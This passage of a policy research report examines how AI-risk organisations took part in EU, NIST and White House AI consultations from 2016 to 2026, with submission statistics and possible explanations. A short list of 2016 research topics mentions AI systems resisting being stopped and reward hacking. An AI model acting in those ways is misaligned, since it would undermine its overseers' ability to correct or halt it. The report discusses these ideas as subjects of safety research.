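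Records of computing power stay in technical files that authorities can request. Clarke and colleagues had suggested that the public database of high-risk systems might eventually include these figures, but the Act does not require this.

### Self-assessment instead of outside testing

The AI-risk organisations lost most clearly on independent assessment. Belfield and colleagues had mainly asked the Commission not to weaken its plan for outside testing centres. The 2021 proposal named eight areas of high-risk use, including recruitment, education and policing. In seven of them, makers would assess their own systems. In the eighth, biometrics, they could do so if they fully applied approved standards. Outside assessment remained for products, such as medical devices, where existing law already required it.

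The Act kept this arrangement, with some changes to the list of uses. The Commission said this was because professional certifiers did not yet have enough experience with AI. Belfield and colleagues had treated the shortage of expertise as a reason to set up testing centres.

Google had requested something close to the result before the proposal came out, but by the same test, this is not enough to show that Google caused the change. Many companies wanted lighter duties, and the Commission had its own practical reason for the change.

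The Act differs from what the Cambridge researchers recommended on two other points. They had opposed any exemption for systems already in use, but the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market unless their design later changes significantly. In 2021 they also asked for the Commission to be able to add high-risk uses outside the eight listed areas, but the Act still limits additions to those areas.

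### "Alignment with human intent"

The Act's article on robustness does not include the sentence on alignment that Clarke and colleagues proposed. The Act comes closer to their related suggestion that it mention mechanisms to stop a system when its inputs or outputs leave a safe range. Recital 75 gives fail-safe mechanisms for operation outside "predetermined boundaries" as an example. A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but does not create a duty.

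Alignment appears in recital 110, on the systemic risks of general-purpose models. The recital lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks identified by "international approaches". The same words appear in the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU and 28 countries signed at a British summit on AI safety in November 2023, a month before negotiators agreed on the Act. The declaration is therefore a much more likely source than any consultation response from 2020 or 2021. AI-risk organisations may have influenced the declaration, but the earlier consultation records cannot show that they did.

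The recital gives companies and regulators a reason to consider loss of control when they assess the most capable models. It includes no test for alignment and does not extend the concern to ordinary high-risk products such as recruitment software, which were the main subject of the White Paper.

### After the 2026 amendments

The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A company selling recruitment software in October 2026 therefore did not yet have to keep the computing records that Belfield and colleagues had wanted, or even assess its own system under the Act.

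From 2 December 2026, the amendments also ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Like the earlier bans, these apply to particular uses of AI, whether or not people can control the system.

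## Was their participation low, and what explains it?

The AI-risk organisations clearly sent few submissions in total. The core organisations sent about 2% of the submissions in NIST's 2019 dockets and a far smaller share of those on the White Paper. But six organisations could hardly have sent many more, so comparisons with other organisations of their size, and with earlier and later years, are more informative.

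### Few for their size?

No comparable figures were found for these organisations' policy staff in 2019, so this sense of "low" cannot be tested directly. Total staff or budgets would be a poor substitute, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) mainly employed people to do mathematics, while a trade association exists largely to deal with governments.

The missing staff figures could reverse the comparison. The core AI-risk organisations answered 39% of the calls with complete lists, and the three digital-rights groups answered 33%. Suppose, for illustration, that the average core organisation had two people working on policy and the average rights group had eight. The core organisations' response rate per policy worker would then be nearly five times that of the rights groups. If the staff numbers were reversed, it would be less than a third.

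Some evidence suggests that the field was short of people. In *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, Wiblin (2017) was recruiting for the field on behalf of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. That autumn the Future of Humanity Institute had four management and administrative jobs to fill, and its recruiter thought very few people anywhere worked full-time on AI strategy. But recruiters tend to stress shortages, and rights groups may have had just as few people working on AI.

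### The White House request of 2016

In June 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public how the United States should prepare for AI. Felten and Lyons (2016), who worked there, reported 161 responses. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces excerpts on safety and the long term, including two from MIRI and one each from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and OpenAI.

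At least three of the five core organisations then open therefore responded (the Center for Human-Compatible AI had not yet opened). Huw Price, a founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also responded but gave only the University of Cambridge as his affiliation. Counting his response as the Centre's raises the total to four of five. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the fifth, may also have responded, because MIRI published only a selection of the responses. These organisations were at least as active in 2016 as in 2019, when half of them answered NIST's request.

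They wrote mostly about research. The Future of Humanity Institute proposed four "shovel ready" topics:

- **Scalable oversight:** keeping a system's behaviour as intended when people can give it little feedback.
- **Interruptibility:** removing a system's incentive to resist being stopped.
- **Reward hacking:** preventing destructive shortcuts to an objective.
- **Value learning:** inferring what people want when they do not state it directly and are not perfectly rational.

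Andrew Critch of MIRI wanted AI researchers to learn the "security mindset" of people who try to break into their own systems to find weaknesses. His colleague Nate Soares explained that the worry was about systems pursuing their programmed goals "all too well", not about machines becoming conscious and rebelling. The Future of Life Institute used almost the same words to the European Commission four years later. Soares also recommended "against broad regulatory interventions", because experts were so uncertain about the future of AI. He preferred research and cooperation between developers to prevent a race.

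Some respondents dismissed the concern. A centre at the US Chamber of Commerce attributed fears of rogue AI to the belief that machines could become sentient, which Soares had specifically denied. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, thought doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, but it still called for funding for "AI Safety Engineering". Respondents could therefore support safety research without believing the more dramatic forecasts.

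The government's report in October took a similar position. It said that long-term concerns about general AI "should have little impact on current policy", because nearly the same measures made sense whether or not those concerns were justified. It also recommended research on longer-term capabilities. MIRI called the result "very promising". An organisation that accepted this reasoning might see little need to comment on every later plan, though MIRI is not known to have given this reason for its absence.

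The core organisations account for about 1.9% of the 161 responses to OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), counting MIRI's two entries as one. Their share would be higher if only substantial responses were counted. Some responses took seconds to write, such as one that reads in full "Use Clarke's three laws!" One person has three entries, and another sent the same text twice.

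### NIST's requests of 2021 and 2024

NIST asked the public for information about AI again in 2021, for a guide to managing AI risks, and in 2024, for work under a presidential order on safe AI. Its lists of comments allow a fairly close comparison with 2019. The 2021 list, *Comments Received for RFI on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, has 106 entries, and the 2024 list has 242. Each count includes one repeat.

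The 2019 and 2021 columns below use the original core and wider lists. The 2024 core figure also includes newer organisations that meet the same definition, and the 2024 wider figure includes Anthropic, an AI laboratory similar to OpenAI. The classifications rely on names, as they did for 2019.

| Submissions to NIST | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with repeats merged | 91 | 105 | 241 |
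| AI-risk organisations, core | 2 (2.2%) | 2 (1.9%) | 9 (3.7%) |
| AI-risk organisations, core and wider | 4 (4.4%) | 4 (3.8%) | 12 (5.0%) |
| Digital-rights groups | 2 (2.2%) | 2 (1.9%) | 6 (2.5%) |
| Business associations | 15 (16.5%) | 11 (10.5%) | 20 (8.3%) |

Participation changed little between 2019 and 2021. The two core submissions in 2021 came from the Future of Life Institute and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. A third, listed under UC Berkeley, had six signatories, two of them from the Center for Human-Compatible AI. It counts only under the looser rule, and including it would raise the core share to 2.9%. Two groups of researchers also wrote about AI safety under their own names. One included Dan Hendrycks, who later co-founded the Center for AI Safety.

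Between 2019 and 2024, core submissions rose from two to nine, while the docket grew to a little over two and a half times its original size. Seven of the nine came from organisations founded after 2020: Apollo Research, the Center for AI Policy, the Center for AI Safety, Control AI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, SaferAI and StakeOut.AI. The other two came from the Future of Life Institute and GovAI, which had been the Future of Humanity Institute's Centre for the Governance of AI before becoming independent. Almost all the growth therefore came from new organisations, as the original ones had hardly become more active.

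Participation in 2019 was therefore low compared with 2024, but not compared with 2016 or 2021. The difference from 2024 is clearer in absolute numbers than in share.

### The much larger calls of 2025

In 2025 the White House asked what to include in its AI Action Plan, and NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses (NITRD, 2025). MIRI responded, as did the Center for AI Policy (*Response to OSTP RFI*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute published recommendations for the plan and probably submitted them too.

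The two certain responses make up 0.02% of the docket, but that share is a poor measure of the AI-risk organisations' participation. According to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), by the think tank IFP, about 93% of submissions came from individuals, and about 95% of those concerned AI and copyright. IFP identified 721 submissions from organisations. Even if MIRI and all nine core respondents from 2024 had responded, they would have made up 0.1% of the docket and 1.4% of the organisations' submissions.

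IFP also used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from those 721 submissions and tagged 605, about one in eight, as concerning evidence of risks. Some called for standard risk tests, outside audits and incident reporting, which AI-risk organisations had asked the European Commission for in 2020. By 2025 many other organisations were probably making such requests too, so the number of AI-risk organisations in a docket no longer shows how much attention AI risk receives.

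A second call in 2025, on federal AI research, drew 333 responses, according to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*. The office said it would also consider comments people had already sent for the Action Plan. An organisation that had commented on the Action Plan could therefore miss the second call and still have its views considered.

Differences between calls also make long-term comparisons unreliable. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of AI consultations in three countries, found that the mix of respondents varied with the government's outreach, the design of the call and local concerns. In Australia, individuals sent only 36% of the responses. The rise between NIST's 2019 and 2024 requests may be partly due to their subjects, since the 2024 request concerned a presidential order on safe AI, which was more obviously relevant to these organisations than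 the 2019 plan for technical standards.

### Too few people to write

A shortage of policy staff would explain why the core organisations mostly wrote jointly, and why submissions multiplied once there were organisations devoted to AI policy. It would also explain why MIRI was absent from all three complete lists but answered the White House in 2025, by which time it had a technical governance team.

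But a submission need not take long. OSTP (2016) set a limit of 2,000 words and did not require an answer to every question. MIRI wrote two responses without a policy department, so it could have written more without one. MIRI may have given policy a lower priority after 2016, when its staff could also spend their time on research.

Organisations had little time to comment on the 2019 draft plan. The joint comment from the Center for the Governance of AI and its partners is on a form dated 19 July, the last day for comments, but it still proposed ten edits. Staffing probably explains why the AI-risk organisations were selective about consultations and wrote joint responses, but not why they chose the ones they did.

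### Research before advocacy

Some people in the field thought it was too early to ask governments for much. Carrick Flynn, who managed the Future of Humanity Institute's AI strategy programme, made this case in a personal essay of 27 September 2017 on AI policy careers. *Disentanglement research*, on the EA Forum, credits him with that term for clarifying a subject whose basic concepts and questions are still confused. The forum serves the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has supported much of the work on AI risk.

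Flynn argued that until researchers had done more of this, most work on concrete policy would have to wait. Nobody yet knew whether a national AI laboratory or strict liability for AI accidents would reduce or increase the long-term danger. Mistakes could be hard to undo, because a group that has lobbied for a law cannot easily get the opposite law passed. He made exceptions for a few requests he considered safe under most assumptions: funding safety research, committing to use AI for the common good and avoiding arms races.

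The commenter klevanoff (*All of klevanoff's Comments + Replies*) acknowledged a wide consensus against acting prematurely but questioned it. Waiting also has drawbacks, klevanoff argued, because other groups recommend policies in the meantime and gain influence with officials. In klevanoff's view, publishing a proposal lets critics improve it, and a small, reversible mistake made early can prevent a worse one later. The commenter asked for more thought about how much uncertainty was acceptable, not for immediate action.

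Both arguments depend on what an organisation asks for. A law on liability can set a precedent that is hard to reverse, but a letter asking NIST to fund safety tests is much less likely to do so. Flynn's reasoning therefore gives little support for ignoring every consultation, and he did not recommend that.

His own institute also engaged with them, both before and after his essay appeared. He wrote the essay in a personal capacity, and it later carried a note saying he no longer endorsed it.

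The wish to do research first is a better explanation for what organisations wrote in the early submissions than for why organisations did not respond. In 2016 MIRI advised funding research, avoiding a race and holding off on broad regulation, which is close to Flynn's short list. By 2020 the Future of Life Institute was asking the Commission for stricter liability rules. Flynn had considered this kind of question unsettled three years earlier.

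At least one person in these circles wanted to start commenting without delay. *NIST draft plan for AI standards development*, a July 2019 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, where many people interested in AI risk write, urged readers to send safety-related comments on the draft and in "all future public comment windows". Its author did not know which kind of comment would have the most influence, and so favoured sending a wide range. The author expected officials to reply that they saw the issue as important and would look into it, and thought this was the right answer for now.

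The appeal had little visible effect. Only three of the comments on NIST's draft came from individuals who gave no organisation. The post shows that readers knew about the draft in time to respond, so a lack of information cannot fully explain why so few did.

### Private advice instead of public comment

An organisation that can speak to officials directly may see less point in responding to a public consultation. AI-risk researchers did have such access. Bostrom, for example, appeared before the Lords, and the Cambridge group held discussions with the Commission. The record cannot show how many other conversations took place.

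The organisations with the best access to government mostly wrote more comments than the others, which suggests that private advice did not replace written comments. MIRI (2016) reported attending a White House workshop on safety and control and, in the same newsletter, told readers how to answer the public request. Bostrom's institute and the large companies with permanent lobbyists were among the most regular respondents.

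Researchers thought there was too little contact with at least one agency. In *Comment Template for Responses to NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, Englander and Wang (2021) told NIST that it should be "proactively reaching out" to AI safety researchers, and suggested six organisations, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI, CSET and Anthropic. The first two had written to NIST in 2019, so the agency already had their views in writing. In a conversation, officials could also have asked how to turn a concern about objectives into a test.

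Englander also wrote that decision makers often dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as "science fiction" without looking at the arguments. Some organisations may not have responded to consultations because they expected that reaction, but the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute still wrote to NIST the same year.

### Questions that left little room

A consultation's subject clearly affected what people could usefully write in response. The White House's 2016 request listed "the safety and control issues for AI" among its topics, as MIRI noted when publishing its response, and at least three core organisations answered. OMB's draft memorandum and NIST's 2019 template left much less room to discuss these issues.

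However, MIRI answered neither of the two broadest calls of 2017–2020, the Lords' inquiry and NIST's first request. Distance may explain its absence from the British inquiry but not from the American request. MIRI is also not listed among the respondents to NIST's 2021 request, which asked specifically about AI risks.

The 2025 call was much less inviting. The White House wanted a plan to sustain American dominance in AI and to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies. MIRI's *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* nevertheless described AI as an existential risk and called for talks with China and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. It also argued that its recommendations were worth adopting whatever officials thought of the risk of extinction. An organisation could therefore raise existential risk even when the government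 had not asked about it.
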